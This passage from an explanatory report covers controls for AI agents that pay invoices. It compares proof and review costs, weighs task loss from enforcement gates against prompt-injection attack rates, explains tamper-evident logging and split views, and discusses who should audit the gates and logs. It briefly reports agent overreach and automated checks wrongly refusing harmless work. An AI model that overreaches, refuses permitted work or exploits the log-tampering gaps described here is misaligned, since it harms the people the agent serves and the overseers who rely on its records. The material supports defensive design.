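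Proving all 10,000 actions would keep eleven GPUs running around the clock and produce about 1.3 tebibytes of proofs a day, which would take 52 hours of processor time to check. Putting four requests into each proof lowers the price to 4.4 cents per request, or 440 dollars a day, but each proof then takes 253 seconds.

Checking the 100 risky actions takes one GPU 2.6 hours. This costs 6.40 dollars if the company can rent the GPU by the minute, but 60 dollars if it keeps one available all day. If all 100 payments arrive together at the end of the month, the last one waits 2.6 hours.

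Reviewing everything by hand would take 42 full-time people. Volunteers in the user study of approval screens needed a median of 33 seconds with the best screen, and at that speed the reviews would still take 92 hours a day. A full proof costs about a twentieth as much as a human review, but the two check different things, so neither can replace the other.

### Longer contexts

An agent's context (the text the model reads before it answers) is often far longer than 4,096 tokens because it includes the company's instructions, tool descriptions, documents and the results of earlier calls. At 16,384 tokens, a Sable proof takes 398 seconds and costs 28 cents. At that length, proving everything costs $2,800 a day, and proving only the 100 risky actions costs $28. At about 32,000 tokens, Sable ran out of memory on a 96-gigabyte GPU.

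The cost rises faster than the length because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Solberg's three proving times for Qwen2.5-32B give a rough formula for a single sequence:

T(u) ≈ 39 + 41.5u + 12u²

T is the time in seconds and *u* is the length in units of 4,096 tokens. A formula with three adjustable numbers can always fit three measurements, so the good fit proves little. However, about half of the work at 16,384 tokens grows with the square of the length under this formula, and Solberg gives the same share for attention, the step that makes these comparisons.

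For a context of 131,072 tokens, *u* is 32 and the formula gives about 3.8 hours and $9.50 per proof. Proving the 100 risky actions would take 380 GPU-hours and cost $950 a day, and proving everything would cost $95,000 a day. These figures extrapolate far beyond the measurements and assume someone solves the memory problem. They suggest that full proofs of long contexts are too expensive for routine use, even though proofs of short ones are cheap.

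An agent may also call the model ten times for one invoice, and proving every call multiplies the cost by about ten. A company could avoid much of this cost by proving only a short final call, in which the gate itself fetches the invoice, the order and the supplier's record and gives the model nothing else. Otherwise, rerunning the model is much cheaper than proving its calls. For 16,384 tokens, a rerun takes 9.6 seconds and costs less than a cent.

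### Work that no longer gets done

The table omits tasks that the gate prevents an agent from completing. Researchers measure this loss by giving agents the same tasks with and without enforcement outside the model.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses one model to write a short program from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents. A fraudulent letter therefore can't add a payment to the program, but the first model has to write code for documents it has never seen. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks that a lead agent delegates to four specialists. It lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They had switched off all of CaMeL's security policies, so separating the two models alone caused this loss. Policies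 on individual tool calls could block more tasks.

The benefit varied greatly between models. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark a company that added it to GPT-5.5 would lose work for no measurable gain in security. Going without CaMeL would still be risky, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model tested in a large exercise, as Peters-Gill and colleagues note.

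How much work is lost also depends on the rule. Palumbo and colleagues compared several on AgentDojo with an older model, GPT-4o:

| Rule | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Only tools that a model selected for this request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Provenance: the user asked for this effect, and its target comes from an acceptable source | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
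| Information flow: no consequential action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The information-flow rule would stop the purchasing agent from paying any invoice it had read, if the gate treats outside invoices as untrusted. The rule reduced task success by 29 points more than the team's own provenance rule did, and prevented almost no additional attacks.

Refusals also add more time than the checks themselves. The average run took 5.9 seconds without a gate, 7.7 with the provenance rule and 10.2 with the information-flow rule. FORGE's decisions took under a millisecond in the team's speed test, and Palumbo and colleagues attribute part of the added time to the extra model calls that follow a refusal.

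A gate can increase task success when its rules describe how to do the job properly. In a simulation of airline customer service, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. When it refused an action, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify, it told agents why so they could correct themselves. But the benchmark counts following the airline's rules as part of success, so this result is weak evidence of what happens when rules conflict with the task.

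Another way to lose less work is to have a model write a new policy for each task. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google in which this model is given only the user's request and the tools' documentation. For a refund, the policy might allow a payment only if the recipient and amount appear in last week's transactions. Task success stayed within a few percent of an unrestricted agent's. Assuming an attacker fully controlled the agent, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but only 62 to 85 percent in a benchmark with longer tasks.

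Longer tasks may also lose more work under information-flow rules, because everything an agent makes from secret data counts as secret too. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents without running a language model. As tasks grew from 4 to 20 tool calls, the share of calls avoidably marked secret increased, unless agents that needed each other's results could communicate directly. Using more agents slowed the spread of the marking, but in the best layouts the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Gregory and colleagues conclude that someone or something must eventually be able to remove the marking. Their measure probably overstates the loss, since it counts every marked call and a real gate would refuse only some of them.

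Some of the tasks that a gate stops would otherwise have been completed unsafely. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that can also remove protected data before the agent sees it. With the gate, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.1 to 60.9 percent, while the share completed both usefully and safely rose from 22.0 to 58.9 percent. Many of the tasks completed without the gate had exposed protected data or made a forbidden change. The test included ten tasks that the gate was supposed to refuse and only five that it was supposed to pass unchanged, so the 18-point fall is a poor estimate of how often the gate would obstruct ordinary work. The researchers work for Redpanda, which runs a production version of the gate.

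The checks also block some harmless work. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that Anthropic's automated check for its coding agent wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real requests. At that rate, the company in the example would have 40 harmless actions blocked each day. If an employee needs five minutes to sort out each one, they would take as long in total as reviewing all 100 risky actions.

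Most alarms would also be false. Suppose ten of the 10,000 actions are bad and the check misses 17 percent of bad actions, as it did in Anthropic's test on real cases of overreach. It would stop about eight bad actions and 40 harmless ones. Staff who see that ratio every day may start to release every held action. Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of held requests rises.

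Waiting for people to give approval also reduces how much work gets done. Anthropic reports that business customers who replaced approval prompts with the automated check complete about 25 percent more code changes. Teams that adopt the feature early may differ from others, and more changes aren't necessarily more useful work, so the amount of work lost to the prompts could be well below what this figure suggests.

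### When a check is worth running

These costs fit into one rule. A check is worth running if

p × L × s > C + D + (1 − p) × f × R

On the left, *p* is the probability that the action is bad, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *s* is the share of bad actions that the check catches and other checks would miss. On the right, *C* is the cost of running the check, *D* is the cost of the delay, *f* is the share of good actions the check refuses, and *R* is the cost of each such refusal.

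This estimate for the 48,000 euro payment assumes that one in 100 payments to a recently changed account is fraudulent, that the company never recovers the money, and that a dollar equals a euro. With the best approval screen in the user study, people caught 75.8 percent of harmful requests and refused 14.2 percent of harmless ones. The expected saving is 0.01 × 48,000 × 0.758, or about 364 euros. The review costs 1.33 euros, and the delay costs nothing if the invoice isn't due yet. If resolving a wrongful refusal takes half an hour and costs 20 euros, that adds an expected 2.81 euros. The total cost is about 4 euros, so the review is easily worthwhile. It would break even if only one such payment in 8,700 were fraudulent.

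Human review can cost more than it saves if another check already catches most of the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment, adding human reviewers to the automated check raised the share caught by only 0.6 percentage points. An improvement that small would save 2.88 euros here, less than the review costs. A ten-minute telephone call to the supplier costs 6.67 euros. Ignoring wrongful refusals, the call saves enough to cover its cost if it catches 1.4 percent of the frauds that would otherwise get through.

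A full proof detects a provider that alters the account number, but not fraud that starts with a forged letter. At 6.4 cents, the proof is worthwhile if providers alter the number in more than one payment in 750,000. At 9.50 dollars, the extrapolated price for a very long context, the rate would have to be about one in 5,000.

If one in 1,000 routine emails is bad and a bad one costs 50 euros on average, the expected loss is 5 cents per email. Neither a human review at 1.33 euros nor a full proof at 6.4 cents can then be worthwhile, even if it catches every bad email. A policy check that catches half of them saves 2.5 cents per email. Cheap checks like this cost almost nothing to run, so their main cost is the good emails they wrongly refuse. If the check refuses 0.4 percent of good emails and each refusal costs 2 euros, the refusals cost 0.8 cents per email and the check is worth running.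 If it refuses 2 percent, they cost 4 cents, which is more than the check saves.

All these probabilities are assumptions, and the rule is based on average losses. A company that one bad payment could bankrupt should spend more on checks than the rule would give.

### Checking only the risky actions

Based on these calculations, it is better to run a policy check on all 10,000 actions and use human review and proofs only for the 100 risky ones. But something has to pick out those 100, and it can make mistakes. Reviewers never see the bad actions that the sorter misses, so if the sorter recognises a share *q* of the bad actions and the review catches a share *s* of those, together they catch q × s. A sorter that misses 17 percent of bad actions, combined with the best approval screen, catches 0.83 × 0.758, or 63 percent.

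A model that reads only the request can't do this sorting well. Tiffany and colleagues point out that the need for human confirmation depends on whether the action is irreversible and how much risk the user accepts, and that the request alone doesn't reveal either. Simple written criteria also fail. Sorting by amount misses a large payment split into five smaller ones. Changing a supplier's account number looks harmless because it moves no money and takes seconds to undo, but it determines where the next 48,000 euros go. Once fraudsters learn the criteria, they will design their requests to avoid meeting them.

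These are good reasons to distrust any particular way of sorting actions by risk, but they don't justify reviewing everything. Treating all actions alike is also a judgement about risk, and it is worse than sorting them. If everything were reviewed, each of the 42 reviewers would see about 240 requests a day. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5 percent of dangerous commands.

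The company can make sorting errors less harmful by treating every unfamiliar kind of action as risky, along with any change to supplier records, credentials or the policy itself. If this doubles the number of risky actions to 200, reviewing them takes 6.7 hours a day, which one person could just about manage. The company should also review a random sample of the actions sorted as routine, which takes 1.7 hours a day for a sample of 50. If 17 risky actions a day end up among the 9,900 routine ones, one day's sample has only an 8 percent chance of including any of them, but the samples from 20 working days have an 82 percent chance. Sampling is therefore too slow to stop a particular fraud, but the company will probably find the fault in its sorting within a month.

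## Logs that reveal tampering

A monthly sample of released actions can expose a fault in the company's checks only if the record of those actions is accurate. Someone who helped send 48,000 euros to a fraudster has a good reason to change that record, and the administrators who run the log can do so most easily. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, treat the log's operator as completely untrusted. They consider it impractical to stop an operator from altering or destroying records on its own computer, so they aim to ensure that someone would notice.

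A reader of such a log has to be able to check three things:

- A particular entry, such as the one for this payment, is in the log.
- Nobody has changed, removed or reordered earlier entries since the reader last looked.
- Every other reader sees the same log.

### Signatures and hash chains

The simplest protection is for the gate to sign each entry. An intruder without the gate's key then can't alter an entry unnoticed, but can delete one without invalidating the signatures on the others.

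A hash chain links the entries together. If xᵢ is the *i*-th entry, the gate computes

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

and signs each cᵢ. Suppose the payment is entry 400 of 1,000. Altering it changes c₄₀₀ and every value after it, so 601 signed values no longer match.

An operator who holds the signing key can recompute and re-sign those 601 values in a fraction of a second, producing a valid chain with a false history. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could do this to their commercial ledger. Only someone who had kept an earlier export would have evidence of the change.

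The company should therefore give the latest value to someone the operator doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor received c₁₀₀₀ on Friday and the operator rewrites entry 400 over the weekend, the value for entry 1,000 will no longer match the auditor's copy. Entries added after Friday aren't protected, and the operator can even delete them from the end of the log without leaving a gap. The company can shorten this unprotected period by sending values more often.

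Hash chains are also slow to check, because an auditor needs every link between an entry and a lodged value to connect the two. Crosby and Wallach calculate that this takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes, for a random entry in a log of 80 million events. Their tree-based log needed about 3 kilobytes for the same check.

### A tree with eight entries

Suppose the log has eight entries with hashes h₁ to h₈. The operator combines the hashes in pairs:

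A = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), B = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), C = H(h₅ ‖ h₆), D = H(h₇ ‖ h₈)

E = H(A ‖ B), F = H(C ‖ D)

R₈ = H(E ‖ F)

The operator signs and publishes R₈, the root of this Merkle tree. If the 48,000 euro payment is the third entry, the operator can prove that it is in the log by sending the auditor an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes h₄, A and F. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, then computes B from h₃ and h₄, E from A and B, and the root from E and F. If the result equals the signed R₈, the payment is in the log.

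At 10,000 actions a day, the company would log 1,048,576 entries in about 105 days. The proof for a log of that size is 20 hashes long, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had six entries, R₆ = H(E ‖ C). The operator sends C, D and E, and the auditor makes two calculations:

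H(E ‖ C) must equal the old root, R₆.

H(E ‖ H(C ‖ D)) must equal the new root, R₈.

Both calculations use E and C, which together fix the first six entries. If the operator had altered the payment after publishing R₆, E would have changed, and no single value of E would satisfy both equations. The auditor can therefore confirm that the first six entries are unchanged without receiving them.

These proofs don't protect a log that nobody checks. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever audit a certain root is free to tamper with the entries under it. Auditors can choose roots at random, as long as every root has some chance of being audited.

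### Certificate Transparency

The best-known logs of this kind record website certificates. A certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website, so a careless or dishonest authority can help an attacker impersonate the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), published as RFC 9162, specifies public logs for these certificates and replaces RFC 6962 from 2013. Its tree is almost the same as Crosby and Wallach's. It adds one prefix before hashing an entry and another before hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a value from inside the tree as an entry.

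Anyone can submit a certificate to a log and receive a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period. Browsers can refuse certificates without such a timestamp. Website owners, or services working for them, watch the logs for certificates the owners didn't request.

Public logs can expose unauthorized certificates if the affected company notices the entries. In 2015, Google found in the logs that an authority owned by Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. But in 2025, Cloudflare acknowledged that it had overlooked unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of its public DNS service, even though some had been logged since the previous year.

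A certificate that nobody submits does not appear in any log, so the protection depends on browsers refusing unlogged certificates. Because the timestamp is only a promise to log a certificate later, an attacker may be able to use a submitted certificate for up to twice the permitted delay before anyone can see it. Allowing that delay might be acceptable for certificates, which their issuers can revoke, but it would be a poor rule for bank transfers. The gate should wait for an inclusion proof before approving large payments.

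### Witnesses and split views

An operator can also keep two logs, showing the finance director a version without the payment to the fraudster and the bank a version with it. Each would have valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can show such split views and that users must therefore treat the log as a trusted third party. Readers could detect the deception by comparing the roots they received, but the specification doesn't include a method for this.

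One solution is to use witnesses, an approach that *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces to a 2016 protocol called CoSi. A witness stores the last root it signed. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Witnesses don't need to see the entries, so the company can use outside witnesses without showing them its payments.

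The number of required signatures determines how many witnesses must cheat for readers to accept two conflicting roots. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must cheat. If readers required only two signatures out of five, the operator could show one version to two witnesses and the other to two more, and no witness would have to cheat.

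### Logs for AI systems

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a transparency log in which Apple records a measurement of all the software it runs on the servers for its larger AI models. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurement matches a release in the log, so a server running unlogged software can't read the request.

However, Apple allows up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing the software. Devices may therefore trust a program before outside researchers can read it. If the program leaks data, researchers can later identify the release responsible, but the users' data will already have been exposed. The log also covers only the programs, and Apple's servers delete each request after answering it, so nobody can use the log to reconstruct what a model did for a particular user.

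The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) working group is standardizing the receipts that a transparency log issues for signed statements. According to Figuera, as of May 2026 none of the group's own drafts covered AI agents' tool calls. Individuals had submitted related proposals to the IETF. In one, a gateway run by the agent's operator signs a receipt for each decision and sends it to a SCITT-compatible log. Another defines a format for signed receipts but doesn't use a transparency log.

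Most tools that companies already use to record their agents' actions offer much less. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, read the documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that would reveal tampering with stored records. NovaFabric combines signatures, trusted timestamps, a Merkle log and witnesses, and it detected all three kinds of tampering tested. It is still experimental, and no independent party has tried to verify its records. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, applies the design of Certificate Transparency to an agent's actions at the operating-system level.

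### Actions that never reach the log

Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes a free tool that signs each of an agent's actions and adds it to a hash chain. Its author says that the chain breaks if someone tries to omit an entry. That is true if someone removes an entry after later ones have linked to it. But if an action such as a payment never reaches the log, the next action links to the one before the payment, and every check passes. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an action gets its number only when the log receives it.

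The gate must therefore write the entry before it releases the bank credential. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured what this costs on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four simultaneous threads:

| When the gate replies | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After signing the entry, without waiting for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After the computer confirms that the entry is on disk | 16 ms | 240 |

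The faster method can lose an entry if the power fails just after the gate replies. Waiting for the disk is more than a hundred times slower, but at 240 requests a second the company could still log a day's 10,000 actions in 42 seconds. Beshane's system also includes a field in each receipt showing whether the entry had reached the disk, so a caller can refuse to proceed without that confirmation.

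Keeping the log on a local disk does not protect it from the operator, who could restore an older copy of the whole log. The gate could hold the 48,000 euro payment until outside witnesses have signed a root that includes the entry. This takes longer, and the payment has to wait if the witnesses are offline.

NovaFabric instead drops records when its storage is full or unreachable, so that recording never stops the agent. This is reasonable for a tool that helps engineers find faults, but it would be dangerous in a gate, because an attacker could fill the storage and then act without being recorded. Even without an attack, the system covered only about 65 percent of the kinds of evidence its test scenarios called for, although it recorded every expected model call and tool call.

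Logging before release also doesn't record payments that bypass the gate. To find them, the company needs an independent record. For bank transfers, it already has the bank statement and can check that every debit has a matching entry in the log.

Figuera proposes something similar for services that don't send statements. The service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log with witnesses. A compromised agent can't forge or alter these receipts, because it never has the service's key. The service learns which encryption key to use from a signed token that the agent presents. If the agent reached the service through an old account that doesn't use such tokens, the owner would probably never find a receipt. Figuera concedes that services currently have little reason to issue receipts. A service that colludes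 with the operator can also sign false ones.

### Accurate records of false statements

Suppose an employee writes "confirmed by telephone" in the supplier file without calling anyone. The gate copies this statement into the log, the witnesses sign the root, and every proof is valid. The proofs are also valid if someone who controls the gate's signing key invents an entry. Seyedkazemi Ardebili accepts that no later check in NovaFabric would detect this.

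The log can still show when someone made a statement. If the employee adds the false confirmation only after the supplier complains, it will appear after the payment in the log, and the employee can't move it earlier or change it without contradicting a root that others hold. Because the statement is fixed, it is easier to disprove if it's a lie. For example, an investigator can compare the logged time and number of the call with the telephone company's records.

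### Private data and deletion

A log that outsiders can read would expose the company's suppliers, prices and prompts. Certificate Transparency has this problem on a smaller scale. Laurie and colleagues warn that people can use its logs to discover the names of websites that would otherwise be hard to find.

The usual remedy is to log commitments and keep the data elsewhere. Each commitment needs a new random number to protect it against guessing. If the company reused one, two payments to the same account would have the same commitment, and readers could see how often it pays that supplier. Commitments also don't hide the time or number of entries, so a competitor may be able to notice a busy month.

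Deletion is a harder problem. EU data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and an invoice from a self-employed supplier contains personal data such as a name, address and bank account number. But removing the entry would change the root, so a legitimate deletion would look the same as tampering.

If the log contains only commitments, the company can delete the invoice and the random number, and the old roots stay valid. Without the random number, someone who later guesses the contents can't test the guess. If the log contains encrypted data, the company can destroy the key instead. Apple uses this method within its servers, which choose new storage encryption keys at every restart and don't keep the old ones.

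Both methods work only if nobody has another copy. A backup may still contain the key, and an auditor may have saved the invoice. Someone can also copy encrypted data from a public log, keep it for decades, and read it if the encryption is ever broken. The company would need legal advice on whether the remaining commitment still counts as personal data. After a deletion, the company also can't use the entry to show what it paid or why, so before deleting anything it should check whether another law requires it to keep the invoice.

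Crosby and Wallach describe a way for the operator to delete old entries and prove that it deleted nothing else. Each entry has a label, such as the year until which the company must keep it, and each hash in the tree has a combination of the labels below it, such as the latest year. If entries 5 and 6 have the labels 2030 and 2032, C has the label 2032. In 2033 the operator can delete both entries and keep only C and its label. An auditor can then confirm that everything under C had expired. The company has to choose the labelling rule when it creates the log, so this method works for planned deletion but not for a supplier who asks for erasure in 2028.

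### An entry for the payment

An investigator who reads the log three weeks later needs to be able to work out what the gate knew and why it released the money. For the 48,000 euro payment, the log should contain the following, with private data replaced by commitments:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Position | Entry number, time, and the identity and software version of the gate |
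| Action | The action digest, with commitments to the amount, full account number and invoice number |
| Authority | The agent, the person or department it acted for, and any token it used |
| Model | The commitment to the model's weights, and the proof, attestation or rerun result, if there is one |
| Inputs | Hashes of the invoice, the order, the letter and the prompt |
| Facts used by the rule | The date the account changed, and who telephoned the supplier, when and on which number |
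| Policy | The exact version of the rule, the result, and the reason for it |
| Approval | The director's signature, its expiry time, and a hash of what her screen showed |
| Outcome | A later entry with the bank's reference and whether the payment went through |

The gate has to write the first entry before the bank acts, so the outcome needs its own entry. Refused payments need entries too. An investigator would learn much more from three refused attempts to pay the new account, followed by a successful one with a different description, than from the successful payment alone.

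Someone may edit a policy without changing its name, so Beshane's system records a hash of the exact text that the gate evaluates. An action's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. If "pay invoice" later includes partial payments, an old entry becomes ambiguous, so Oswal and Cadeddu keep every version of each definition and link each record to the one that applied.

The company must also keep the documents behind the hashes, or the investigator will be able to confirm that an invoice existed but not read it. When the company exports part of the log, the export should state which period it covers and whether any entries are missing. Oswal and Cadeddu's system once got this wrong, and they now require an export to count as incomplete whenever the software can't determine whether entries are missing.

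With these records, an investigator can follow the decision step by step without running anything. Running the agent again is riskier. NovaFabric can replay the model's recorded answers, but the agent's tool calls still go to the real services unless another safeguard blocks them. Without that safeguard, replaying this case could send the fraudster another 48,000 euros.

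## Who should audit the gates and the logs

Premise 5 of the argument for gates requires someone trustworthy to notice when another premise fails. Suppose an administrator at the company shortens the waiting period for changed bank accounts from thirty days to three, and the gate then pays 48,000 euros into an account that was changed six days earlier. The gate applied its rule correctly, and the log contains the new rule, the payment and valid signatures for both. Nobody will notice the fraud until someone reads the entry about the rule and asks why it changed.

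Catching it involves four separate jobs:

- Checking the gate's code and policy, including every later change to them.
- Holding the keys that sign policies, log entries and payments.
- Watching the log and comparing it with outside records such as bank statements.
- Acting on what turns up, for example by restoring the old rule, cutting off the agent or asking the bank to recall a transfer.

A company can do one of these well and still lose its money. It might pay experts to read every line of the gate's code but let the administrator who edits the rules also run the log. Or an accountant might notice the shorter waiting period on Friday but have no authority to stop payments before Monday.

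### Who holds the keys

Accountants have long separated duties so that one dishonest employee can't complete a fraud alone. For example, the person who registers suppliers doesn't approve payments to them. Separating duties for a gate mostly means deciding who holds which key.

The administrator in the example could act alone because the gate accepted any rule he saved. The gate should accept a new policy only if it is signed by two of three people from different departments, such as finance, security and internal audit. The bank credential should be kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key but never reveals it, so no employee can copy the key. Whoever runs the log shouldn't choose its witnesses.

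An auditor whose key can release payments would also need to be audited. A key that can only stop payments is much safer to give out, because someone who steals it can delay the company's payments but can't take any money. This doesn't apply where stopping is itself dangerous, as it might be for an agent that controls cooling in a power station.

Spreading the keys widely creates the opposite risk. If two of the three policy signers lose their keys, nobody can correct a faulty rule. The company can keep an emergency key in a safe, provided the gate alerts the other key holders whenever someone uses it.

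### Candidates for the job

The possible auditors differ in what they can see, how well they understand it, whether they have reasons to hide a failure, and what they can do about one.

| Candidate | Access | Competence | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent or gate | Its own code, rarely the customer's records | High for software, low for the customer's business | Low | Can repair the product |
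| Company using the agent | All its own records | Knows its suppliers, may not understand the code | Low | Can stop payments at once |
| Paid audit firm | Whatever the contract allows | High for financial controls, uneven for AI | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Can refuse a clean report |
| Government institute | Whatever a law or agreement allows | High, but with few staff | High towards the company, lower towards politicians | None unless a law grants it |
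| Several parties with opposed interests | Each sees part of the picture | Mixed | High if they can't easily collude | Each can withhold a signature |
| The public | Published records only | A few experts | High | Complaints, lawsuits, lost business |
| Other AI systems | Whatever someone gives them | Fast but unreliable | Doubtful | Only what someone delegates to them |

The company using the agent should monitor the gates and logs daily. It has the invoices and telephone records, and it loses the money if a fraud succeeds. But it is a poor choice as the only monitor, because its staff may have taken part in the fraud and its managers may prefer to keep an embarrassing loss quiet. An internal audit department that reports to the board instead of the finance director reduces these risks, but it is still part of the company.

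The developer knows the gate best and can warn all its customers after finding a fault at one of them. However, it would also have to admit to them that its product failed. A developer may also not check the records it has good access to. Anthropic, for example, reviewed its old records only after OpenAI's disclosure.

A company can't dismiss a government institute for reporting unwelcome findings, and the institute can receive secrets that a developer would never show a competitor. But no institute has the staff to inspect thousands of payment gates. It is better suited to writing tests that others apply and to examining the few developers of the most powerful models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a similar arrangement in law, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four risk areas, including cybersecurity and loss of control,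 and a government agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared this to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they fly. Because such an agency would inspect models rather than gates, it could miss a badly configured gate that lets a safe model pay a fraudster.

Parties with opposed interests can check one another with little effort because each already has some of the evidence. The bank has its own record of every transfer. The real supplier knows whether it changed banks, which inspecting the gate's code cannot reveal. An insurer that covers fraud has a direct interest in good rules. The arrangement fails if the parties' interests converge, as they might if the bank and the company both want to avoid publicity, or if all the parties rely on the same faulty software.

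The public can check published code and the roots of a log, but not a company's invoices. Even when records are fully public, someone has to read them, as Cloudflare's overlooked certificates showed.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Audit firms have the time and training to test controls, but the company they audit normally chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this arrangement matters for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

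Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each factory three times a year, measure its pollution and report to both the factory and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out properly at a textile plant, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

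The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which the researchers randomly assigned to a new system for two years:

1. Each factory had to use an auditor chosen at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

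Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

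Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under one system with its audits under the other. This is good evidence that the firms responded to incentives, and that replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones was not the main cause of the improvement.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of higher pay or repeat visits. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat visits, for instance, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

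A second team can measure a factory's pollution again, but nobody has a list of the faults that a gate's auditor ought to find. The auditor's supervisor could create one by planting faults, such as a policy change without a valid second signature. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's theoretical work on this type of contract, in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. If five faults are planted, an auditor who signs the report without reading the log will miss all five, while an auditor who finds 90 percent of faults has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing them all, assuming the faults are independent.

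AI auditing so far resembles the ordinary system in Gujarat more than the reformed one. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will fund its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

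Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid auditor can still lose access if a company stops inviting it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no fee from the companies it assesses, although it accepts free computing credits. In its report on OpenAI's July incident, the team admits that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that worries about discouraging future investigations affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but the team stands by its conclusions.

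METR seems willing to publish criticism anyway. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### How browser makers withdrew trust

Certificate authorities also choose and pay their own auditors. But they have another reason to follow the rules, because browser makers decide which authorities' certificates their browsers accept, and a certificate that browsers reject is almost worthless.

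In 2011, intruders used the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

Symantec was much harder to remove because many websites used its certificates, and rejecting them all immediately would have cut off those sites' visitors. After the unauthorized google.com certificate of 2015, Google found that Symantec had let other companies issue certificates without supervising them properly. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would withdraw trust in stages, and it finished in October 2018. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from another large authority, Entrust, which had repeatedly failed to make promised improvements.

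The web's certificate system works because it divides the jobs. Website owners and researchers watch the logs, auditors examine the certificate authorities' practices, and browser makers enforce the rules. This arrangement also gives a few companies a lot of power. Google was setting up its own certificate authority in 2017, so it had a commercial interest in a market whose rules it was enforcing.

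For the 48,000 euro payment, the bank is in the best position to act as the browser does, by refusing any instruction that lacks a correctly signed policy or an inclusion proof from the log. It has less incentive than the browser, though, because refusing payments annoys customers, and the bank may not have to cover a loss that the customer authorized. An insurer could strengthen that incentive by covering fraud only when the bank makes these checks.

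### Six days with OpenAI's logs

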